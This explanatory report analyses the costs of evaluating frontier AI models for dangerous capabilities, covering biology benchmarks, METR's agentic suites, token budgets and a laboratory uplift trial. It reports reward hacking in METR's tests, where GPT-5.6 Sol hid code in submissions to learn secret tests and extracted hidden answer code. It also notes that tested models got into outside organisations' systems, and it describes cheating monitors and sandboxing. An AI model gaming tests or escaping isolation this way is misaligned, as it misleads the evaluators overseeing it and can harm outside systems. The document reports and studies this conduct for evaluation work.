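Developers charge by the token, a fragment of a word, so the cost of a run depends on how much the model reads and writes. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) quotes $75 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.1, an older but expensive model. At that price, running VCT would cost about $240 if the model wrote 10,000 tokens per question, and about $1,600 if it wrote 65,536, the limit in Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). Reading the questions and images would add a little to both figures.

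Newer models may well cost more to run. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of five to ten a year between April 2024 and November 2025. But over the same period, running frontier models became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because they were larger and reasoned at greater length. Even a tenfold increase would raise the cost of a VCT run from $1,600 to only $16,000, or 4% of the estimated cost of building the test.

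Running the benchmark takes little time. If each answer takes three minutes and the evaluator can send 20 questions at once, 322 questions take about 50 minutes, and ten repetitions take about eight hours. The Frontier Model Forum says that relative assessments with benchmarks can be completed "within days". Much of the difference between the running time and the length of the whole assessment is staff time.

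### What still takes people's time

Staff need to check for refusals because scoring software normally counts them as wrong answers. Meta tested its Code World Model (CWM), a relatively small programming model, alongside three other open models. One of these, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, refused 3% to 4% of the questions on two private biology tests. On a test the size of VCT, that would be 10 to 13 answers for staff to read, and counting them as wrong could lower the score by up to four percentage points. Staff can avoid most of this work if the developer supplies a helpful-only version in time.

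Finding a good prompt takes some trial and error. Meta tried a range of system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each question, and reported the best result in each area. CWM's default prompt instructs the model to reason before it answers, yet it seemed to do best on the text-only chemistry and biology questions with no system prompt. An evaluator can prepare the list of prompts beforehand but can only find out which one works after getting the model. Meta also ran common benchmarks on the comparison models to make sure its set-up wasn't lowering their performance.

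Formatting errors can also make a model look weaker than it is. CWM and Llama 4 Maverick sometimes gave multiple-choice answers in the wrong form, so Meta used a language model to extract the intended choice. Laurent and colleagues had a similar problem with GPT-5.2 Pro. Its interface did not accept the necessary file types, so its score on questions that came with files was artificially low.

Open answers take the most work to grade. The original LAB-Bench used multiple choice partly to make grading easier. LABBench2 mostly asks for free answers, because a researcher at a bench has no list of options to choose from. For questions with many correct solutions, such as designing a DNA fragment, the team wrote software that simulates the laboratory reaction and checks whether the design works. The protocol questions include an added instruction to name only one error, since models tend to suggest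 several and one of them might be right by luck.

Other free-text answers need a specialist or a language model to compare them with the answer key. At five minutes per answer, a specialist would need about 27 hours to grade one run of a 322-question test. A language model can grade them in minutes, but someone still has to check a sample of its decisions. The key may also be wrong. SecureBio found a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with the experts' answers, and settling these takes more expert time as models improve.

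### How many questions a score needs

A benchmark score is an estimate, because the questions are only a sample of those the experts could have asked. If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

If a model answers half the questions correctly, the standard error of its score is 5 percentage points on 100 questions and 2.5 on 400, so halving the error takes four times as many questions. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so a score of 50% on 100 questions is compatible with a true rate from about 40% to 60%. The standard error of o3's VCT score is about 2.8 points. At the same score, it would be nearly 5 points on the 101 questions without images, which Meta used for CWM.

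Repeating a benchmark run removes only part of the uncertainty in the result. A model's answers vary between attempts, and averaging over ten attempts reduces that variation. But all ten attempts use the same 100 questions, which may happen to suit the model. Meta notes that its own confidence intervals combine these two sources of uncertainty.

An evaluator can do better than a random sample by choosing informative questions. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. In its common two-parameter form, the probability of a correct answer is

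P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The information a question provides about a model's ability is a²P(1 − P), where P is the model's chance of answering correctly and a measures how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. With a = 1, a question the model has an even chance of answering correctly provides 0.25, while one it answers correctly 95% of the time provides less than 0.05. The evaluator estimates a and the difficulty, b, of each question from the results of many earlier models, keeps the most informative questions, and predicts the new model's full score from its answers to those.

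According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, the 2024 project tinyBenchmarks used this theory to cut MMLU, a general-knowledge test, from 14,000 questions to 100, with an error of about 2%. A year earlier, Perlitz and colleagues studied HELM, a collection of 42 test scenarios that cost up to $10,926 per model to run. They found that evaluators could use 100 to 200 times less compute and still rank the models in nearly the same order.

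According to the same April 2026 article, these methods still work for fixed sets of questions, but they yield savings of only 2 to 3.5 times on agentic tasks because every task is a long run with its own random variation. Biology benchmarks are becoming more agentic. Many LABBench2 questions require a model to search for papers or databases, and models do much better on some of them when they can also run code. These methods may therefore save less on newer biology benchmarks than on fixed sets of questions.

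Shortening a test of dangerous capabilities also saves much less. VCT has 322 questions, so shortening it a hundredfold would leave three. At the prices above, this would save at most about $1,600 per run, and the $0.4 million cost of building the test would stay the same. The method also needs results from many earlier models, which a new or private test may lack. Shortening makes more sense when an evaluator wants to test a long series of checkpoints, or when specialists grade by hand. Cutting 322 open answers to 100 would reduce grading time from 27 hours to about eight.

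### Ranking models and applying a danger threshold

Ranking models takes fewer questions than testing whether a model meets a threshold, because models that take the same test face the same easy and hard questions. Suppose models A and B answer the same 100 questions and get the same result on 84 of them. Of the other 16, only A gets 12 right and only B gets 4 right. A leads by 54% to 46%, and the standard error of that lead is about 4 points. If each model had answered its own random set of 100 questions, the standard error would have been about 7 points.

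Comparing a model with a danger threshold doesn't offer this advantage. If a developer has decided that a score of 50% requires stronger safeguards, A's 54% on 100 questions leaves a range of roughly 44% to 64%, which includes scores on both sides of the threshold. Narrowing the margin to 4 points would take about 600 questions. The savings that Perlitz and colleagues reported concern ranking, and a shortened test that ranks 30 models almost perfectly may not help a developer decide whether one of them has crossed the threshold.

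A short test is enough when the model is far from the threshold. For example, a score of 20% on 100 questions has a standard error of 4 points, so it is more than seven standard errors below a threshold of 50%. The Frontier Model Forum describes a practice in which developers start with a subset of a benchmark and expand to the full set if the first scores come close to a level of concern.

Adding questions to a benchmark can make its score more precise, but it can't fix a badly chosen threshold or show how much dangerous capability the score represents. The Forum warns that near a level of concern, a small gain on a benchmark could correspond to meaningful progress towards a dangerous capability, and nobody can yet reliably predict how one translates into the other.

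### What saturation adds to the price

Until recently, a developer could argue that a model was safe because it knew less than an expert. According to METR's post, models now outperform experts on most biology benchmarks, so developers can no longer make that argument. Ho and Berg consider a high score highly ambiguous, though a low one is a good sign that a model adds little risk. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) says it is understudied whether high scores translate into help in a physical laboratory.

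The formula C = F/N + m expresses the loss if N counts only the models for which the evaluator can still use the score to answer their question. The table leaves out m, the cost of the runs, because it is small by comparison.

| Models for which the score is informative (N) | VCT, building cost per model | LAB-Bench, building cost per model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $200,000 | $1,450,000 |
| 5 | $80,000 | $580,000 |
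| 20 | $20,000 | $145,000 |

METR's post makes the same point, calling it a major penalty that models beat most benchmarks within months. VCT is an extreme case, because SecureBio found that the first model to beat the median virologist was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had released in February 2024, more than a year before the results came out. By then it was too late to clear a new frontier model on the grounds that it knew less than a virologist.

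VCT could still distinguish between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 37.6% and o3 43.8%. In June 2025, Ho and Berg judged that, of the three most common biology benchmarks, only VCT was not largely saturated, because even the best model was far from a perfect score. Whether a test is saturated therefore depends on what it is used for. A test that can no longer rule out a risk may still track progress for another year or two.

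Replacing a test means paying much of the fixed cost, F, again. LABBench2 followed the original LAB-Bench after about two years. Laurent and colleagues report that models score 26 to 46 points lower on it, so scores again have room to rise. But much of the added difficulty comes from finding sources and handling files, and those tasks may not be what stops an attacker.

The table is too pessimistic if N includes weaker models, which far outnumber frontier models. Meta tested CWM on parts of LAB-Bench and on VCT's text questions, among other tests. It didn't have to build these two benchmarks, so it paid only for the runs and the staff time. Meta found that CWM consistently scored at or below comparable open models, and released it. The Frontier Model Forum considers such comparisons often sufficient for models below the frontier.

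Meta screened CWM by comparing it with open models that were already available, and Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) likewise rates the company's model Beam against comparable open-weight models. Such a comparison can show that a release adds little to existing risk, but not that the existing risk is acceptable. If each new model only has to match the last, the accepted level of risk can rise without anyone deciding that it should.

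Anyone can download CWM's weights and try to retrain the model. Meta did not retrain it for harmful purposes before testing, so its low scores apply to the model as released and don't show how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it.

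## The cost of building and running agentic suites

An agentic suite takes a lot of time and money, both before and during the release window. METR collected about 2,500 hours of attempts by skilled people to calibrate its tasks. Running a suite on one new model can cost from a few dollars to around $100,000, depending mostly on how much text the model may read and write. Staff also need days to repair broken runs and read what the model did. METR's computers could in theory finish its main test in about a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

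### Writing the tasks

METR calculates its time horizons mainly from two suites. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) has 189 tasks in 78 families of similar tasks, according to *Think Fast* (2026), a paper that reuses the public part of HCAST. RE-Bench has seven open-ended problems in machine learning research, and each should take an expert about eight hours.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes an HCAST task as consisting of instructions, starter files and scoring software. In one task, the model gets data in one format and examples of the same data in another, works out the conversion rules and writes a script that applies them. This takes a person just under an hour. The task's author has to prepare the files, make sure the scoring software accepts every correct solution, and block ways of getting the score without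 doing the work. METR also had somebody complete each task at least once to confirm that the instructions were sufficient.

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its combined suite from 170 to 228 tasks by adding 73 and removing 15. It also changed 53 of the 155 tasks it kept, so about a third of them needed some correction less than a year after METR first published results from them. In 40 of the 53 it revised the task itself, and in the other 13 it revised only the estimate of how long people need. METR usually revised or removed a task because its description was confusing, it was easy to cheat on or its scoring contained an error. This maintenance belongs in the fixed cost, F.

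Cybersecurity tasks may also need material that evaluators have to buy. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular cyber benchmark, in which models would find and exploit serious unpublished vulnerabilities. To do this responsibly, he said, EquiStamp would have to buy information about such flaws on the exploit market, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million. OpenAI used that many in its extra test set for Astra, but they were already public. Public flaws cost far less but may turn up in a later model's training data.

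One AI company dismissed Canal's concern, saying its model could find new vulnerabilities on the open internet by itself. Using the model this way would save the purchase price, but specialists would still have to confirm each flaw, build a task around it and keep it secret. An unpublished flaw also loses much of its value as a test once someone else publishes it, which may happen after it has been used to test only a few models.

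### Isolated environments

The model works in a sandbox, an isolated environment that contains the task's files and tools and should keep the model from accessing anything else. METR developed its own software for this, Vivaria, in 2023, and has since moved to Inspect, an open-source framework from UK AISI. A new evaluator can start with Inspect and avoid most of that development work.

Changing platforms also takes work, because scores may shift. METR compared five models on the same tasks in both systems and found that two, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better in Vivaria. METR attributes this to the models being somewhat sensitive to the scaffold. The estimated time horizons stayed within the earlier margins of error, but METR had to rerun the tests to establish that.

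Secure isolation and monitoring became a larger cost after models under test got into outside organisations' systems in 2026. Some of the extra work falls to task writers. Some HCAST instructions refer to material on the internet, so an evaluator who cuts off internet access has to put copies of it inside the sandbox and check that people can still complete the task. Staff also have to watch the runs and be able to stop them. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios that tighter sandboxes and monitoring help, but that it is hard to build a sandbox that can hold a much smarter model. If he is right, evaluators will have to spend money on isolation and monitoring again as models improve.

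### Timing people on the same tasks

Human baselines have the best published figures of any part of the building cost. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts totalling 2,529 hours. HCAST and RE-Bench accounted for 558 of the attempts and almost all the hours, at about 4.5 hours per attempt, because nearly all the other attempts were on tasks lasting seconds.

Only 286 of the 558 attempts succeeded, so METR paid for almost nine hours of work for each usable time measurement. An appendix to the same paper gives about 460 HCAST attempts for those 286 successes, which would mean a lower failure rate. In a note on research costs, METR prices skilled programming work at $150 an hour. At that rate, the 2,529 hours of work would cost about $380,000 before bonuses and supervision.

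METR's contractors had about five years of relevant experience on average and worked in the same environment as the models. METR recorded their screens and voices to prevent cheating, and paid bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others. Staff watched 50 of the recordings closely. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer, so short baselines, though cheap, partly measure how clear the instructions are.

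*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports 71 expert attempts at RE-Bench. At eight hours each, they took at most 568 hours, which would cost about $85,000 at the same assumed rate. The experts also needed one to six H100s, the processors commonly used to train AI models. At the article's price of $2.50 an hour each, these would have cost between $1,420 and $8,520, so even here the experts' time cost at least ten times as much as the hardware.

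Evaluators can reduce this cost by hiring fewer or less expensive people, but that changes the measurement. METR gave outside contractors five real problems from one of its own software projects, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the project's maintainers. An evaluator who times newcomers instead of maintainers will record longer task times, which will make the model's time horizon appear longer.

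METR's payment scheme distorted the results too. Contractors could earn more by making a quick guess or giving up and moving on to another task. METR set each task's length from successful attempts only, and expects this to make the hardest tasks look shorter than they are. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* expresses distrust of the baselines for the same reason.

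*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blog post by ErnestScribbler (2026), estimates how much the treatment of human baselines affects the results, using code that an AI model mostly wrote. Including the failed human attempts raised the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the margins of error by 14%. The rate at which time horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Cheap baselines may therefore be good enough for following a trend, but a developer whose safety threshold is a fixed number of hours needs better ones.

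### Why tasks of many hours are scarce

METR paid contractors for up to eight hours per task, and often fewer than half of them succeeded on the longer tasks. Suppose an evaluator wants completion times from three successful attempts at a task that takes a 40-hour working week, and half of all attempts fail, but only at the end of the week. The evaluator would need six attempts, or 240 hours of work, which would cost $36,000 at $150 an hour. Human baselines for 30 such tasks would cost more than $1 million. The evaluator would also have to find specialists who are free for a whole week.

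Long tasks are also harder to design. A week-long project can have many acceptable results, but METR's scoring software needs one clear test of success. METR also included very few tasks in which a single mistake ruins the attempt, partly because these would have made human baselines more expensive. In a real attack, an intruder who sets off an alarm may not get another try. A suite with affordable human baselines may therefore leave out some of what makes such attacks difficult.

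METR has mostly dealt with the cost of timing people on long tasks by estimating how long the tasks would take them. Its January 2026 update raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31. The extra tasks still made the results more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the point estimate to 2.3 times.

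The benefit did not last long. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. By May, METR's current results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones. In one open-ended task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. Evaluators therefore can't yet count on models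 to design evaluations for them. Open-ended tasks also add to the cost per model, m, because specialists have to grade every new model's work by hand.

METR has also tried using an existing record of human work. For its note on research costs, it chose the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR interviewed two prolific contributors, whose answers implied that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. Two interviews cost far less than months of contractor time, but METR calls the resulting estimate highly uncertain. The method also requires a public problem on which people have made steady progress, and a developer may have trained its model on that problem.

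### What one run costs

Once a suite exists, the evaluator pays for every attempt. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that compares agents on shared software, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts with nine models and nine suites. That is about $1.84 per attempt, or $494 for one model on one suite. Most of these suites test everyday work such as coding, customer service and finding things on websites, so these prices are only a rough guide to the cost of dangerous-capability evaluations.

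The $40,000 covers a single pass, which may give a misleading picture of an agent's reliability. On τ-bench, a test of customer-service tasks, an agent can succeed on 60% of tasks in one run but on only 25% in all of eight runs. Eight passes would cost about $320,000.

Costs also vary enormously around the average from one suite to another, as the figures below from *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* show. The ranges reflect different models, scaffolds and token budgets or, for RE-Bench, different numbers of processors.

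| Suite | What one run covers | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproducing results from 45 papers | $2 to $510 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fixing 50 software problems | $4 to $1,600 |
| GAIA | General assistant tasks | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| RE-Bench | Seven research problems | $140 to $840, processors only |
| MLE-bench | 75 machine-learning competitions | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Replicating 20 papers from scratch | About $9,500 |

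In RE-Bench and MLE-bench, the model being tested trains other models, so the evaluator pays for processors as well as tokens. METR's six attempts at the NanoGPT speedrun cost more than $10,000 in total. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most attempts, because each agent had continuous access to four H100 nodes (servers containing several processors). METR thinks a more efficient set-up would have cost much less.

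Grading can also be expensive. PaperBench grades attempts at its 20 papers on 8,316 criteria in total. Grading one attempt at every paper costs about $1,320 with a cheap language model. With OpenAI's larger o1 model it would cost about $16,600, which is more than the cost of running the attempts.

### How the scaffold changes the price

The cost of running an agentic suite depends on the model, the scaffold and the token budget. The scaffold determines how many steps the model takes, how much earlier text it rereads at each step, and how often it retries. In one comparison of agent set-ups, the most expensive cost 33 times as much as the cheapest on the same tasks.

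Suppose an agent takes 100 steps, each of which adds 2,000 tokens to its record. If the scaffold gives the model the whole record at every step, the model reads 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second and 200,000 at the last, or about 10.1 million in total. If the scaffold passes on only the latest 20,000 tokens, the total is about 1.9 million. That costs less than a fifth as much (ignoring the discounts some developers give for repeated text), but the agent may lose information it needs.

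A more expensive set-up does not always score higher. On the web-browsing suite Online Mind2Web, one combination of scaffold and model cost $1,577 and solved 40% of the tasks, while another cost $171 and solved 42%. The models also differed, so the results can't be attributed to the scaffold alone. In METR's test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the model's estimated time horizon was below an hour with OpenAI's Codex scaffold and 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's usual one, although the tasks were not exactly the same. An evaluator who tries only one scaffold therefore risks paying more than necessary and getting a score that is too low.

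### Why shortening a suite saves little

The most credible way to shorten an agentic suite is to keep only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. This cuts the cost by a factor of 2 to 3.5 and still ranks agents in nearly the right order. It would reduce the $320,000 cost of eight passes of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard to roughly $91,000 to $160,000.

Evaluators can shorten question-and-answer benchmarks far more than agentic suites, because a small subset of the questions is often enough to show the differences between models. Even in a shortened agentic suite, each task requires a long run and its result varies between attempts, so the evaluator has to pay for several attempts.

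Removing easy tasks may also save less than their number suggests. In a hypothetical suite of 60 short tasks that use 100,000 tokens each and 20 long ones that use 20 million each, dropping all the short tasks would remove three quarters of the suite but save less than 2% of the tokens.

METR suggests getting more information from each attempt instead. With a continuous score, such as how much faster a program runs, evaluators can detect a difference between two models in fewer attempts than with a pass-or-fail score. This works well for optimisation problems but not for tasks such as breaking into a system, where partial progress is hard to score.

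### What UK AISI found about token budgets

The token budget affects both the price and the result. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which describes work from 2026, reports performance across a range of token budgets instead of the usual single score at a fixed limit. The researchers measured models' success rates, reliability, token use and the hardest task they could solve, using several public suites and their own set of narrow cyber tasks.

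On the cyber tasks, success rose steadily with the token budget. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens per attempt, and some of these took up to 50 million. The newest models kept improving beyond 100 million. On two public suites of software engineering tasks, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%.

The effect on the time horizon was larger. UK AISI measured the 80% time horizon, the length of task that a model has an 80% chance of completing. For the best models, the estimate on cyber tasks rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per attempt to about 14 hours with 50 million. An evaluator with the smaller budget would have reported a time horizon about one-seventh as long. The larger budget also made progress look faster. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about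 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens.

UK AISI also compared how long tasks take people with how many tokens models need. For 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, the researchers took the smallest number of tokens with which any model had succeeded. If h is the time a skilled person needs, the number of tokens grows roughly in proportion to

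h^α, with α between 0.7 and 1.0

If one task takes a person eight times as long as another, a model needs roughly four to eight times as many tokens for it. UK AISI's rule of thumb is thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These round numbers rise faster than this ratio implies, so they are better for a first guess at a budget than for a precise calculation. Individual tasks vary widely around the trend, and the researchers have tested it only for software and cyber tasks.

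A low token limit mainly cuts off the longest tasks, which are often the most important for safety. One of UK AISI's cyber ranges (a simulated network that the model has to break into) would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens.

METR saw less benefit than UK AISI from a high token limit when it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest limit until then, and found only modest gains beyond 5 million. The two findings are compatible because UK AISI included newer models and different tasks. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model in UK AISI's study stopped improving within the usual token limit. UK AISI thinks extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit.

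An evaluator can estimate results at several token budgets from one set of attempts with a high limit, if the software records when each attempt succeeded. To estimate the result at 2.5 million tokens, the evaluator counts every attempt that needed more as a failure. UK AISI and METR both use this method. It may slightly underestimate performance at the lower limit, because some models submit an answer only when the scaffold reminds them that they are running out of tokens.

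The high limit is still expensive, and part of the money buys no additional performance. The philosopher Toby Ord explains in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that METR lets models continue until their performance stops improving, and sometimes spends many times more than it needed to reach that point. The extra spending makes sense for a safety test, because the evaluator has to be sure that the model could not have done better, but it makes METR's total spending a poor guide to what the performance costs.

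Estimates of that cost differ widely. Ord calculates from a METR chart that GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour of human work replaced on 45-minute tasks and about $120 per hour on two-hour tasks, the same as his figure for a human programmer. He suspects that the chart overstates the prices of OpenAI's models. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that current frontier models cost roughly 3% as much as people on tasks at the models' 50% time horizon. Six attempts at each of 30 eight-hour tasks would cost about $5,200 at 3% of $120 an hour, and about $173,000 at the full $120. A planner can narrow this range by running a few long tasks on an existing model before the window opens.

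### A worked example, and the delays that remain

An evaluator can estimate the computing time and cost with two short formulas. If a suite has n tasks, k attempts per task and a budget of B tokens per attempt, and the developer allows R tokens per minute at a price of p per token, then at most

time = nkB/R and cost = nkBp

In a hypothetical example, a suite has 78 tasks, as in UK AISI's comparison, and the model makes five attempts at each, for a total of 390. The developer limits usage to 5 million tokens a minute and charges an average of $5 per million.

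| Budget per attempt | Total tokens | Time at the rate limit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 975 million | 3.25 hours | $4,875 |
| 10 million | 3.9 billion | 13 hours | $19,500 |
| 50 million | 19.5 billion | 65 hours | $97,500 |

These are upper limits, because a successful attempt normally stops before using its whole budget. They are close to the true cost when the model fails most of the tasks.

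The rate limit applies to all attempts together, so starting more copies of the model doesn't help once they reach it. Testers told Axios that several groups often share one access point. If three groups share the limit equally, the run with 50 million tokens per attempt takes 195 hours, or just over eight days. An evaluator with three working days couldn't complete it at any price. Only the developer can remove this delay, so evaluators would benefit from agreeing with it on a number of tokens per minute before the window opens.

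Even with no rate limit, an agent has to take its steps in order, because each one depends on the result of the one before. If a difficult attempt takes 2,000 steps of 30 seconds each, it lasts almost 17 hours. Some tasks also have a fixed duration. An attempt at an RE-Bench problem may last eight hours, and one at an MLE-bench competition 24 hours. Running all the attempts in parallel can shorten the suite only to the length of its longest attempt.

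Faults in the test environment can force evaluators to repeat runs. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard reports, from a review of its logs, that such faults affected roughly 40% of runs on two suites. If the same share of the 390 attempts needed repeating, the evaluator would have to rerun 156. At 50 million tokens each, the reruns would take up to 26 more hours and cost up to $39,000. Staff can avoid much of this delay by testing the environments on an older model beforehand, although a new model may use the tools in ways that expose new faults.

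### Staff time during the window

METR's description of its process shows why an evaluation that needs a day of computing takes one or two weeks. Staff first set up secure access to the unreleased model and deal with any unfamiliar behaviour in its interface. After elicitation on a small set of practice tasks, they start the main test, which has six attempts per task and about 1,000 attempts in total. They often have to restart some of the runs because the infrastructure breaks or a task is faulty. They also check whether the model had enough tokens.

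Developers can shorten the first part. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI provided a guide for outside assessors on setting up its Codex scaffold. Even so, METR doesn't have the staff to test every important model. At the time of its May 2026 update, it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a published time horizon.

Reading the attempts takes many hours. If half of the 390 attempts in the example fail and staff spend 20 minutes reading each failed one, they need 65 hours, which cost $9,750 at $150 an hour. That is twice the cost of computing with the small token budget and a tenth of the cost with the large one. With the large budget, the gap would be smaller in practice because longer attempts take longer to read. An evaluator who raises the token budget without adding staff will have more evidence than the staff can examine.

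Successful attempts also need checking, because scores alone can be misleading. On the original version of τ-bench, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard had to withdraw a scaffold after the logs showed that it was leaking test data.

METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag runs for suspected cheating, and several people then review each flagged run. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, this screening left 27 of 385 runs to read. In an earlier check, the same monitor had caught 95% of known cases of cheating by other models. Screening saves a lot of time as long as cheating is rare and people can agree on what counts as cheating.

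GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR (2026) had tested with its standard scaffold. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

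The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting cheating as success raised the estimate by only about an hour for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but multiplied it by more than 20 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Each way of scoring these attempts has a drawback. Counting them as failures may underestimate the model, since it might also have been able to solve the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks most useful to METR for assessing a strong model.

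METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was unlikely to make fully automated AI research possible, based instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Running more attempts on the same tasks would have cost more without resolving how to score them.

Better task design is part of the remedy. METR believes that the wording of the instructions and the scaffold's prompts affect how often a model cheats, so clearer rules and better-protected scoring software could make the next test easier to interpret. Staff can do most of this work before the testing window opens, but a stronger model may still find a weakness they missed, and they would then have to repair the task and rerun it.

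## The cost of uplift trials and shorter studies with people

An uplift trial in a laboratory takes months, so it doesn't fit into any disclosed release window. In 2025 the research non-profit Active Site ran what was then the largest public trial of whether AI models help novices with laboratory biology. It cost $1.9 million, and its sessions alone lasted eight weeks. Desk-based studies and expert red teaming take far fewer hours, but they don't test manual laboratory work.

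### Preparing a laboratory trial

Researchers first have to turn a threat into tasks that novices can attempt safely and staff can score. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the paper on the trial, describes five: handling small volumes of liquid with a pipette, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a low-risk virus that can't multiply on its own, and measuring an amount of RNA. The middle three represent the essential steps in building a virus from its genetic code, and the main measure was the share of participants who completed all three.

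Each task had a pass mark and an easier milestone. Participants received a goal but no instructions for reaching it, and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

A pilot shows whether the tasks are feasible and roughly how often people succeed. Based on its pilot work, the team expected 18.8% of novices to complete the core sequence with the internet alone and 40.4% with AI models. The tasks proved much harder than expected. On the second day of the trial, the team had to relax the rule for moving on from the pipetting task because so few people had passed. After the sessions, but before the analysts knew who was in which group, it also cut the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of the original because the supplied materials made the first target unrealistic. A larger pilot might have exposed both problems, but it would have delayed the start of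 the trial.

An ethics board and a biosafety committee approved the protocol and every amendment to it. A board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security advised on the design and decided whether the results were safe to publish. Two of the funders, the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on the advisory board, though neither had authority over the design.

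METR's post reports that setting up and running the trial took four people's dedicated attention for more than a year, but doesn't break that time down. The sessions took only eight weeks, so most of the time must have gone on other work, such as designing tasks, getting approvals and finding participants.

### Recruitment, sessions and scoring

The team advertised around Boston for adults who had no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience and were free for the whole study. It aimed for 160 participants and enrolled 153. Most were undergraduates, and half were studying a biological subject. Everyone took safety training and a four-hour introduction to using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 to the group with models and 76 to the group with only the internet.

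The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. Participants attended 37 sessions on average, for a combined total of about 22,600 hours. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, their time would have cost about $450,000, or roughly a quarter of the budget.

Both groups could use search engines, scientific papers and YouTube on laptops that the team supplied. The model group could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The team blocked AI tools for the internet group, both on the laptops and on the network. It also barred both groups from studying the tasks at home, which a real attacker could do.

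The participants knew which group they were in, but the people scoring their work did not. Two couriers collected samples labelled with codes and mixed those from both groups before passing them on. The analysts wrote their statistical plan and computer code before they learned who had used models. The paper came out on 18 February 2026, almost six months after the last session, so even if a trial had been ready to start when a model appeared, its results would have come out about eight months later.

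### What the trial found

Four people in the model group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The model group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. On this measure alone, the models could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

| Task | Internet and models | Internet only |
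|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| Whole core sequence | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Growing cells was the only task on which the models' effect came close to statistical significance (P = 0.059). The gap was clearer among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, where 80% of the model group succeeded, compared with 63% of the other group. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner. These results suggest a real effect on one skill, but the researchers tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests, and excluding dropouts can unbalance two randomly chosen groups.

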